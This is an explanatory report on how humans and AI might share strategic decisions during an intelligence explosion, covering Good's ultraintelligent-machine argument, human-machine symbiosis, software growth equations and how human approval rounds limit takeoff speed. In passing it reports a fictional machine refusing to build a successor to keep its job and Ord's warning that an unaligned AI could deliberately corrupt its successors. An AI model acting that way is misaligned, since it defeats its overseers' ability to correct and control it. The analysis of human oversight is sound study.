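# Sharing strategic decisions between humans and AI during an intelligence explosion

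## What an intelligence explosion is and what sharing strategic decisions would mean

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI, making its capabilities rise far faster than human researchers alone could make them rise. The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) observes that leading AI companies increasingly talk about having an AI system design and build its own successor. If that happens, somebody has to choose what the successor should be good at, how fast to go and when to stop. People could keep those choices, lose them, or share them with AI systems. This report is about sharing them.

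Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process behind an intelligence explosion. AI systems help build more capable successors, which then help build the next ones. Ord uses the term broadly to cover cases where people still do almost all the work, cases where AI does all of it, and loops whose gains soon fizzle out, so RSI in this sense need not lead to an explosion. By this definition, RSI has already begun in a small way, since AI has found faster methods of multiplying matrices and helps write the code of new AI systems.

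Some researchers define an intelligence explosion more narrowly. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. They described an intelligence explosion to the interviewees as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process sustains itself and "no longer requires human intervention". People could still take part in such a process, but because somebody wanted them there and accepted the drawbacks, not because the work would stop without them.

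Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (2005) contrasted a soft takeoff, which takes years, with a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours (about four days) and give no obvious warning. A company board that meets monthly would probably not meet during a hard takeoff.

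Alignment, the degree to which an AI system acts in human interests, is separate from the question of who decides. A well-aligned system could make every decision on people's behalf, and people could keep full authority over a badly aligned one for as long as they were able to overrule it. But the less people can trust a system's aims, the more important it is that they control the decisions.

### Good's argument

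The classic statement comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only three sentences for it. Spelled out, the steps are these:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
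2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Steps two and three follow almost directly from the definition. The fourth also assumes that the better machines design better machines themselves, which Ord notes is only implicit in Good's text, and that each round yields enough to power the next. Later writers have tried to settle the second assumption with growth equations.

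The argument also needs somebody to build the first ultraintelligent machine. Good thought this would be a short step from human-level AI. If engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. An earlier essay, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the same step. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more than one with that of a small lizard, and matching the baby Newton would add a small percentage. Engineers would then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good offered no evidence for these cost ratios and labelled the 1965 paper speculative. In 1962 he guessed that this would happen in 1978, and in 1965 he still thought it more likely than not to happen in the twentieth century. Both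 forecasts were wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on when the machine is built.

Good also considered an objection from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. He treated the refusal as a minor engineering problem, but it is also an early example of a machine having a say in whether self-improvement goes ahead.

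According to James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, people who quote the passage usually leave out the condition about docility. They also leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Taken together, the two statements imply that people need the machine but do not know how to control it, so they have to ask it how. Its answer is worth having only if it is already docile, which is what they wanted to secure. A few years earlier, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) had described what is now called alignment, writing that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

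In Good's 1962 essay, the machines begin as advisers and offer "useful political and economic suggestions". Good wanted there to be, sooner or later, a single machine under the control of the United Nations. But if America and Russia built the first two, he wrote, the machines might hold a summit conference and would presumably decide to join into one, which he called a possible route to world government. People would keep custody of the machine, but the machines would have made what might be the largest political decision of the century. Good was at least half joking (the paragraph ends "Oracles of the world unite!"), but within a few lines he had moved from machines that advise to machines that decide, without remarking on the change.

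Turing expected no sharing of decisions between humans and machines. In 1951 he wrote that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

### Improving people and machines together

A second tradition starts from partnership between people and machines. Good also thought that until an ultraintelligent machine existed, the best intellectual work might come from people and machines in a very close, "symbiotic" relationship. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had already argued for such a relationship at length.

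Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, took the term "symbiosis" from biology, where it describes pairs such as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which depend on each other to reproduce and feed. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers would do the routine work between decisions. He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years", but conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not be able to do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. If the partnership took five years to develop, that left fifteen years to use it. "The 15 may be 10 or 500," Licklider wrote, and he expected those years to be the most creative in human history.

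Licklider also described some large control systems of the 1950s that looked like partnerships from outside, but whose operators mainly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate. The operators were there "more to help than to be helped", and he refused to call such systems symbiotic. The distinction is still useful because a person's presence in a process is weak evidence that the person directs it.

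In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, proposed improving a trained person together with that person's tools, language and methods. He wanted to begin with computer programmers, partly because better programming would speed up the research itself. He planned to have a group of four to six people develop aids for their own programming and feed every gain straight back into the work. He called this the "basic regenerative feature". It resembles recursive self-improvement with people inside the loop. Somebody has to learn to use each gain, so the tools cannot get far ahead of their users, and the loop can go no faster than those users learn.

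Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) named the two routes artificial intelligence, which builds a separate mind, and intelligence amplification, which makes people (or people with their computers and networks) more capable. Vinge thought Good had avoided the most disturbing part of his own argument, that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Amplification seemed easier to him because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in the human brain. He suggested, among other things, "more symmetrical" decision aids, in which the user guides the program as much as the program informs the user.

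Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than building AI, but he did not. Amplified individuals might form "a rather sinister elite", and evolution has left humans with a deadliness in competition that a mind built from scratch might lack. By 2005 he claimed only that amplification, even if it did not slow the transition, could let researchers keep up as the runaway came closer, and so allow "some thoughtful consideration and control".

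Licklider and Good both justified the partnership by a difference in skills: machines are fast and accurate, and people have judgment and imagination. But Good also noticed that in chess, many ideas that take imagination for an amateur are routine for a master, and that machines do routine work well. This tradition's weakness is that the human contribution shrinks as more of it becomes routine. If the partnership depends on people being useful, it lasts only as long as they are, and after that they need some other way to keep a share in the decisions.

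### Strategic and operational decisions

A strategic decision sets a goal, direction, pace or stopping point, while an operational decision settles how to carry out a task that somebody has already set. Suppose an AI laboratory is preparing a training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data. Deciding whether to make the model better at AI research or better at medicine is strategic. Tuning the code so that the same run finishes sooner on the same chips is operational.

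Seventeen of the 25 researchers described a similar progression, which Field and colleagues sort into three stages. AI first speeds up researchers' work, then handles research sub-tasks by itself while people keep control of the high-level direction, and finally runs whole research cycles. One professor said that in the last stage "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would try to remove the humans. The sample is small and self-selected (182 people were invited), so it shows how some informed people picture the path, not how likely that path is.

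Operational work can also shape strategic decisions. In 1957 Licklider logged his working hours and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. What he chose to attempt depended "to an embarrassingly great extent" on what was clerically feasible. The same could happen in a laboratory. If AI does the operational work and reports which projects would take few resources and which look hopeless, it already influences what people choose to pursue. Some strategic decisions can shift to AI this way without anyone having decided to hand them over.

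### Five forms of sharing

Shared control means that both people and AI systems have real influence over strategic decisions. The five forms below are working definitions for comparing cases, and the literature has no agreed list. A single laboratory could use more than one at once.

1. AI advises and people decide. Good's machines with their political suggestions belong here. The adviser's influence lies in which options it presents and how it describes them.
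2. People set direction and AI executes. Licklider observed that instructions to computers specify courses while instructions to people specify goals, and he expected computers in due course to work out their own procedures for stated goals. On paper this form leaves AI no strategic decision at all. It counts as sharing because a broad goal, such as "make the next model better at research", leaves a great many choices open.
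3. Both must consent. Much depends on what happens when they disagree. If a new training run needs both signatures, either side can halt the work. If runs follow one another automatically and stopping needs both signatures, either side can keep the work going.
4. Each decides in its own domain. People might control spending and public release, for example, while AI picks the research ideas. Somebody still has to rule on which domain a new question falls into, and whoever does that holds rather more than a half share.
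5. People delegate but can take the power back. Engelbart included a fictional demonstration in which a researcher starts a process and then remarks that the computer is "now in the executive seat". It asks him questions for about a minute and finishes. Taking the power back is easy when the delegation is that short and its owner is sitting in front of the screen.

### Four tests of the human share

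These forms describe who is entitled to decide. To judge whether that entitlement has any practical value, it helps to ask whether people understand the options, have time to judge them, can refuse without unbearable consequences, and can reverse the choice afterwards. These four tests are also working definitions, and each is a matter of degree.

In a note to the 1962 essay, Good proposed that people would tend to credit a machine with a judgment when it had made a decision whose logic its designers and programmers did not fully understand. By that criterion, people stop fully understanding a machine's decisions early, at about the point when it begins to exercise judgment. To share those decisions, they don't need to follow every step, just as a minister doesn't follow every calculation behind a budget, but they need to know what the options are and what would count against each.

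Licklider thought that business moves slowly enough for briefings and conferences, whereas a military commander should not count on having more than ten minutes for a critical decision. An intelligence explosion would push a laboratory's managers towards the commander's position. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis, believed that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research group Forethought, cites his recollection as a warning about rapid AI progress. It is one participant's view of something that didn't happen, but it fits the ordinary experience that people have fewer options when they are rushed.

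How much a laboratory loses by refusing depends heavily on its rivals. Vinge argued that all advances in automation bring such a competitive advantage that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". If he is right, a laboratory can always refuse, but it loses some of its position each time. Vinge mostly asserted this rather than showing it. Ord lists restrictions that governments or an industry could adopt, including monthly limits on capability growth and compulsory pauses at certain levels. If such rules also bound its competitors, a company would lose less by refusing.

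Reversal probably gets harder with every round. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones and declined to guess what principles they would use, so people who wanted to go back might no longer know how the current system worked. Worse, Ord adds, a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Switching off the latest model would then fix little, because people would need to identify a system from before the corruption and return to it.

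An arrangement that formally gives people more control can do worse on the tests than one that gives them less. Suppose a board votes on the goal of the next training run. An AI system has drafted the three options, no director can follow the reasoning that separates them, and the vote is in two hours. A competitor launches next week, which makes it hard to say no. Once the new model takes over the research, nobody at the company will be able to carry on without it. Formally, the AI advises and people decide, but the board fails all four tests. Another laboratory might let AI choose its research goals for a month at a time. If its staff can follow the monthly account, spend a week reviewing it, realistically say no and restart from an earlier model, they have more control than the board does, even though they have formally delegated more.

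## The growth model of self-improving AI software

Good's argument assumes that each improvement in AI is enough to produce the next. Better AI can do more research, but further improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the assumption holds only if the first effect is strong enough to overcome the second. Economists have long studied these two effects in industries from farming to semiconductors, and several groups have now applied their equations to AI. The equations matter for shared control because they indicate how much time people would have and which inputs somebody could withhold, although they contain no term for who makes the decisions.

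### Three feedback loops

In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three loops through which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI finds better training algorithms, produces training data and gets more out of existing models. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, taking over the research that companies such as Nvidia and TSMC do today. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips, which includes building the factories and mining the raw materials.

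Each loop has its own delay. A new leading model takes about three months to train, although adjustments to a finished model can take only days. Putting new chip technology into factories and producing the chips in quantity takes many months, and building a new chip factory takes years. The paper predicts that the software loop will start first, partly because its delays are the shortest, the work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can record their own staff doing it.

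| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months | About 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years | About 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Later loops add to earlier ones, so the paper puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for the software and chip technology loops together and about 90% for all three. It describes these estimates as very rough, and they exclude human obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

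The loops also differ in how many people could influence the outcome. The leading company already has everything a software explosion needs. Forethought expects that such an explosion would most likely happen in the United States and could leave power with one country or even one company. An explosion that also needs better chips would involve firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. One that needs many more chips would involve mining, construction and energy, and would favour places that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states. A supplier that can refuse to deliver has some leverage over the pace. Few outsiders would have that leverage in a software explosion, so the decisions would fall to the company's managers, any government with authority over them, and the AI.

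### Deriving the software model

The software model adapts an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces growth. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also start from it:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level. By one measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, had fallen 700-fold by 2026. L is the amount of research labour, δ is a constant, and dA/dt is the rate at which A rises.

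The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. But researchers who work at the same time pursue overlapping ideas, so λ is usually below 1. At λ = 0.6, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by about 52%.

The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency, δ L^λ A^(−β). With β = 0.5 and a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate drops by about 29% every time efficiency doubles. Industries have generally needed more and more research effort to keep growing steadily. Cunningham and colleagues cite historical studies of software, including one by Daniel Eth and Davidson for Forethought in 2025, which likewise find that software progress does not accelerate without a further feedback loop.

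AI researchers supply that further loop. Let C be a fixed stock of computing power. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so AI labour is L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and the growth rate becomes δ C^λ A^(λ−β). Its direction depends on the exponent λ − β. If λ is larger than β, growth gets faster as software improves, with no extra chips and no extra people. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. The condition λ > β is the same as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

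Above that threshold, the equation produces singular growth, in which A reaches infinity at a finite date. No physical process does this, and Genewein, Franklin and colleagues note in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report mostly from Google DeepMind, that friction normally bends such curves into an S-shape long before the singularity, though nobody knows where the bend would come for AI research. The equation also assumes that every gain feeds back immediately, but Ord shows that singular growth requires the generation time, the time one round of the loop takes, to shrink rapidly towards zero.

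### Two examples on either side of the threshold

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.2. When software efficiency doubles, the number of AI researchers also doubles, which multiplies the growth rate by 1.52. But ideas have become harder to find, which multiplies the growth rate by 0.71. Together, these effects make growth about 7% faster, so the next doubling takes about 7% less time than the last.

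If λ stays at 0.6 and β rises to 0.75, then r = 0.8. The extra researchers still multiply the growth rate by 1.52, but the greater difficulty of finding ideas multiplies it by 0.59. Growth is about 10% slower after each doubling, so each doubling takes about 11% longer than the one before.

These small differences compound. Suppose the first doubling takes one month in both cases. With r = 1.2, software becomes a trillion times more efficient after 14 months, and the equation reaches infinity less than a month later. With r = 0.8, the same trillionfold gain takes about 48 years.

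The two cases differ much less early on. The first thousandfold gain takes about seven and a half months with r = 1.2 and about seventeen months with r = 0.8. A company board would find either pace hard to keep up with, and for most of that time it could not easily tell which case it was in. Much of the debate about intelligence explosions concerns whether r is above or below 1, which greatly affects where the process ends but has less effect on whether people have time to think in the first year.

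### Estimates of r, size and speed

r can be measured from past growth. As ideas get harder to find, software keeps improving at a steady rate only if research effort grows just fast enough to compensate. In the equation, β times the growth rate of A then equals λ times the growth rate of L, so r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L.

Forethought cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that range from 0.8 to 3.5 across several areas of AI. It also reports an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025), who allowed for kinds of progress other than efficiency and made further adjustments. If λ is 0.6, each doubling takes 87% longer than the last at the bottom of that range and 26% less time at the top. Because the range includes both rapid slowdown and rapid acceleration, Forethought gives the software loop only about even odds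 of accelerating.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at about 1, because software efficiency, research staff and computing power have each roughly tripled every year. But the estimates they cite for efficiency growth vary. A recent one, tenfold a year, would make r about 2.1, while another, 2.5-fold, would make it about 0.8. The data are also hard to interpret because nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and AI labour.

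How far a software explosion could go is even less certain. Forethought's trillionfold figure is the product of two guesses. The first AI to match top human experts might take 100,000 times as much computation to train as a person's brain uses in learning, and software might eventually become ten million times more efficient than the brain. If the past relationship between effective compute and capability holds, a trillionfold gain equals about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Forethought finds two kinds of software explosion fairly plausible: one that fades after roughly a thousandfold gain, and one that yields a millionfold gain or more within months. It suggests that effective compute could, in theory, double at most every day or so, about 100 times the recent pace.

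Software progress that can't accelerate by itself could still do so with help from other parts of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. For example, better chips speed up software research, and better software speeds up chip design. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. A matrix records how strongly each sector speeds up every other one, and growth accelerates when the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a measure of the combined strength of all the loops, exceeds 1. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of research elsewhere produced a singularity within six years.

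That result makes r for software alone less decisive, since a value somewhat below 1 might still be enough. But Davidson is an author of the Forethought article, the study with Eth, the study with Houlden and the network paper, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be.

### Limited compute for experiments

In the basic model, AI researchers need chips only to run on, but real research also uses many chips to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and experiments used the rest. With a fixed number of chips, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

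*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that whether an explosion occurs depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). In the notation used above, the paper's conditions for an explosion are as follows.

- If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, and the condition is still λ > β.
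- If σ is exactly 1, thinking helps only in proportion to its weight in research. The condition becomes (1−γ)λ > β, where γ (gamma) is the weight of compute. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, any γ above one sixth stops the acceleration.
- If σ is below 1, the supply of compute caps how much research can happen, however many AI researchers there are. Software progress then accelerates only if β is negative, so that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

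Whitfill and Wu point out that with a negative β, a constant number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without any AI. Since that has not happened, a σ below 1 would be strong evidence against the theory of a software explosion.

Nobody has a good estimate of σ. Whitfill and Wu tried to infer it from how companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds that the limited data rule out a software explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but adds that nobody knows whether they must. More efficient software lets the same chips run more and more tests if tests on small models reliably show what will work on large ones, but not if only near-full-size tests are informative.

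There is some evidence that algorithmic progress depends on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that better algorithms have improved efficiency about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If this difference is inherent to algorithms, a company whose computing power stopped growing would soon get little from new ones. However, companies may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they were scaling up and looking for them. With a fixed stock of chips, they would look for different algorithms, and past progress is a poor guide to what they would find.

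### Tasks that resist automation and work that resists division

A few tasks that AI can't improve much can hold up everything else. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training process with two necessary parts that use equal amounts of compute. If AI can improve only one part, even reducing that part's compute to zero only halves the total. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model. The likely result is a growth spurt that ends when the part AI improves less accounts for most of the remaining compute. Some tasks also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

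The usual reply is that the bottleneck shifts as AI automates more tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reaches a similar conclusion from what it calls indirect evidence. This is a fair reply to the claim that a single hard task would rule out explosive growth. But the condition is hard to meet, because the tasks that remain longest are presumably the hardest for AI.

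Another objection is to treating λ as constant. With a constant λ, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) finds this implausible. No number of engineers will double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, then install them, then test them. People or AI can usefully do only so much research at once, and raising that limit takes research too.

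In Trammell's model, the effect of automation depends on how fast the ability to divide up research improves. If it improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the ordinary model holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technology, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves more slowly than the technology, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely. An r below 1 still rules out an explosion in this model when other inputs stay fixed, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one.

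Copies of an AI model can share code and experimental records without years of training, which might allow a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But copies also tend to share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He proposes giving growing groups of AI agents the same research problem and a fixed period to solve it, to see when additional agents stop helping. Until someone runs this experiment well, the value of λ at the relevant scale is a guess. Trammell still thinks that automated research will probably produce a technological explosion.

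### How strong the loop is now

The derivation assumes that AI does all the research, so doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. Today people still do part of the work, so effort rises by less. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, to estimate how much less. On past trends, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score. For research effort to double as well, each point must raise research productivity by about 15%. If r is 1, this 15% is also their threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

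One estimate of how close the companies are to a self-sustaining loop compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that gain is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, a doubling of software efficiency would raise research effort by a little under half, and the loop would fade without growing inputs from outside.

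Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They also think the gain per point is rising, so a two-year average may understate its current value. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. This is a much larger shortfall than the gap between 9% and 15%, but most of the difference could come from a single input. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a loop five to ten times too weak corresponds to a true productivity gain of only 1.3- to 1.6-fold over those 16 points, instead of fourfold. Gains that small are not far-fetched,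 since technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 reported gains of 1.4- to twofold. Any estimate of how close the loop is to sustaining itself therefore depends heavily on how much one trusts engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them.

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) sums up Naam's case in four points. AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. Each gain in capability produces a smaller speed-up than the last. Faster progress requires exponentially more computing power and money. And AI progress shows no sign of accelerating so far.

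The second and third points are compatible with an explosion. Diminishing returns mean that β is above zero, which believers in an explosion accept, but the loop fades only if β exceeds λ. According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last and that ideas are probably getting harder to find. Their findings make an explosion less likely but don't rule it out.

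Naam's fourth point has held up less well. Smith describes a November 2026 METR report on Anthropic's internal research. The report found that progress had accelerated in late 2025, and it includes a guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It relies on unpublished data and on Anthropic's own measure of capability, so outsiders cannot easily check it. Even if the report is right, it doesn't establish that r is above 1, because progress should speed up while AI takes over research from people whatever the value of r. The growth paths for r above 1 and r below 1 diverge afterwards, when there are no more people to replace.

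Smith also reports the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from very weak to extraordinarily strong within a few years. In both fields, AI can check its answers and practise thousands of times, and persistence and wide reading help. This is a good reason to expect that AI will quickly learn to do the tasks it cannot yet do. It answers the compute objection less well, since checking an idea about training large models may take a lot of compute, unlike checking a proof.

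A shortage of good data could also hold AI back. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 essay by the researcher Ege Erdil and two co-authors for this view. They also cite the opposite view, that most new algorithms make better use of existing data, and note that AI could help build the environments in which later models train. Even Naam expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology, and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

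### Computing power as a brake

The model assumes that AI does all the research, including choosing what to try next. It does not include goals, since A measures the software's efficiency, not what people use it for. The main thing left for people to control is C, the supply of computing power.

How much control that gives them depends on r. Suppose that in the first example, with r = 1.2, a board or a government switches off half the chips. Progress immediately slows by about a third, but it regains its earlier pace after software efficiency doubles six more times, and then keeps accelerating. With r = 0.8, the same cut also slows progress by about a third, but software gains never make up the loss. Keeping the growth rate steady in that case requires about 19% more computing power for every doubling of software efficiency.

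When r is below 1, the process therefore slows down unless chip suppliers keep agreeing to supply more. When r is above 1, it speeds up on the chips it already has, so people must step in to stop it, and they would have less and less time to agree to do so.

The obstacles that critics describe would give some people more influence. If experiments need a lot of computing power, the owners of chips can control the pace of research while chips are scarce. If AI can speed up coding but lacks research taste (the judgment about which problems matter and when to abandon an approach), companies have a practical reason to let people choose the direction of research until AI acquires that taste.

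The public also has a little of this leverage. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such opposition could slow an explosion that depends on a growing supply of chips, but it would do much less to slow a software explosion in data centres that are already running.

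## How human decision time limits the speed of self-improvement

AI laboratories work in rounds, designing, training and testing a model before using it to develop its successor. The growth equations for AI software instead treat self-improvement as a smooth process. Ord shows that the length of these rounds largely determines what kind of explosion is possible, and each round can include time for people to make decisions.

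### Improvement in rounds

Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also happens in rounds, as sound leaves the speaker, reaches the microphone and comes out louder. Ord notes that if the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, so short that a smooth curve describes the rise well enough. The steps in AI research, by contrast, can last months or years.

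Ord writes A_n for an AI system's capability after n rounds:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

Here f(A_n) is the gain that a system with capability A_n achieves in one round. If every round takes the same time, capability cannot reach infinity by any date, however steeply f rises, because only finitely many rounds come before that date and each adds a finite amount. With f(A) = A², for example, capability reaches infinity at a finite date in the smooth version of the equation but not in the version with rounds. Growth in rounds is still extremely fast, since capability starting from 2 passes ten trillion in five rounds.

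Ord shows that growth can keep accelerating without leading to a singularity, although under the standard economic model such acceleration would be a sign that one is approaching. In Ord's example, a capability measure grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year, compared with about threefold at a steady 10% a month. Ord also shows that, without strong assumptions about future growth, no finite stretch of data can settle whether a singularity is approaching.

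### The theorem on generation times

Rounds need not all take the same time. If T_n is the generation time of round n, Ord's theorem is that growth is singular if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … add up to a finite total.
- Capability rises without bound as the rounds continue.

If all the rounds together take infinite time, only finitely many finish before any given date, and they can't add up to infinite capability. If the total time is finite, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and by then capability has passed every finite level, provided it has no ceiling.

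Ord illustrates this with an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI supplies all the labour behind Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing speed. Each doubling makes the AI researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year and the third takes half a year, and the infinite series of doublings ends after 4 years. The tenth doubling would take about a day and a half, and the twentieth two minutes. Nobody can develop and manufacture a new generation of chips in two minutes, and Ord presents the example only as a toy model.

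Shrinking rounds lead to a singularity only if their total time is finite. Suppose the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on. About 12,000 of them fit into the first ten years, and the last of those takes less than an hour. But the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity, even if each round multiplies capability by an enormous and rising factor. If the rounds shrink very slightly faster (as 1/n^1.01 instead of 1/n), growth can be singular even when each round adds less capability than the one before. That singularity would take about a century to arrive, so a singular process is not always the more urgent danger.

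### The phases of an explosion

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink all the way to zero. Some loops take decades, such as developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology. Better pretraining, the main stage of training a model, takes months. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software around the model, in seconds, but that improves only a small part of the whole and probably soon runs out of gains. If generation times do stop falling at some minimum, and each round multiplies capability by a constant factor, an explosion has these phases:

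1. Human researchers produce ordinary exponential growth.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate climbs.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and growth levels off.

The limits of silicon chips, neural networks or training data could set the ceiling far below any limit on intelligence itself. The minimum generation time determines the pace of the third phase.

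None of this makes self-improvement safe. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of human-only progress. Ord warns that this would already introduce many of the dangers, because safety research, deliberation inside the company and society's ability to respond might not speed up with it. Ord gives this warning despite saying, in a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, that self-improvement probably won't start an intelligence explosion.

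### If people must approve every round

The following argument is an inference from the theorem, which Ord does not apply to human approval. Suppose people must examine and approve each new AI system before it can start work on its successor. Every generation time then includes their deliberation. If that deliberation always takes at least some fixed minimum, even an hour, the generation times cannot add up to a finite total, and growth cannot be singular.

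In Solomonoff's example, if each round included a week of human deliberation, five rounds would finish in four years instead of infinitely many. But the later rounds would each take little more than a week, so computing speed would soon be doubling almost weekly.

In a less extreme example, each round takes 100 days and multiplies capability by 1.5. AI can take over 80 days of the work, and people spend the other 20 days making decisions.

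| AI's part of the round | Human decision | Whole round | Capability gain in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 days | 20 days | 100 days | About 4.4-fold |
| 8 days | 20 days | 28 days | About 200-fold |
| Almost nothing | 20 days | 20 days | About 1,600-fold |
| 8 days | 2 days | 10 days | About 2.7 million-fold |

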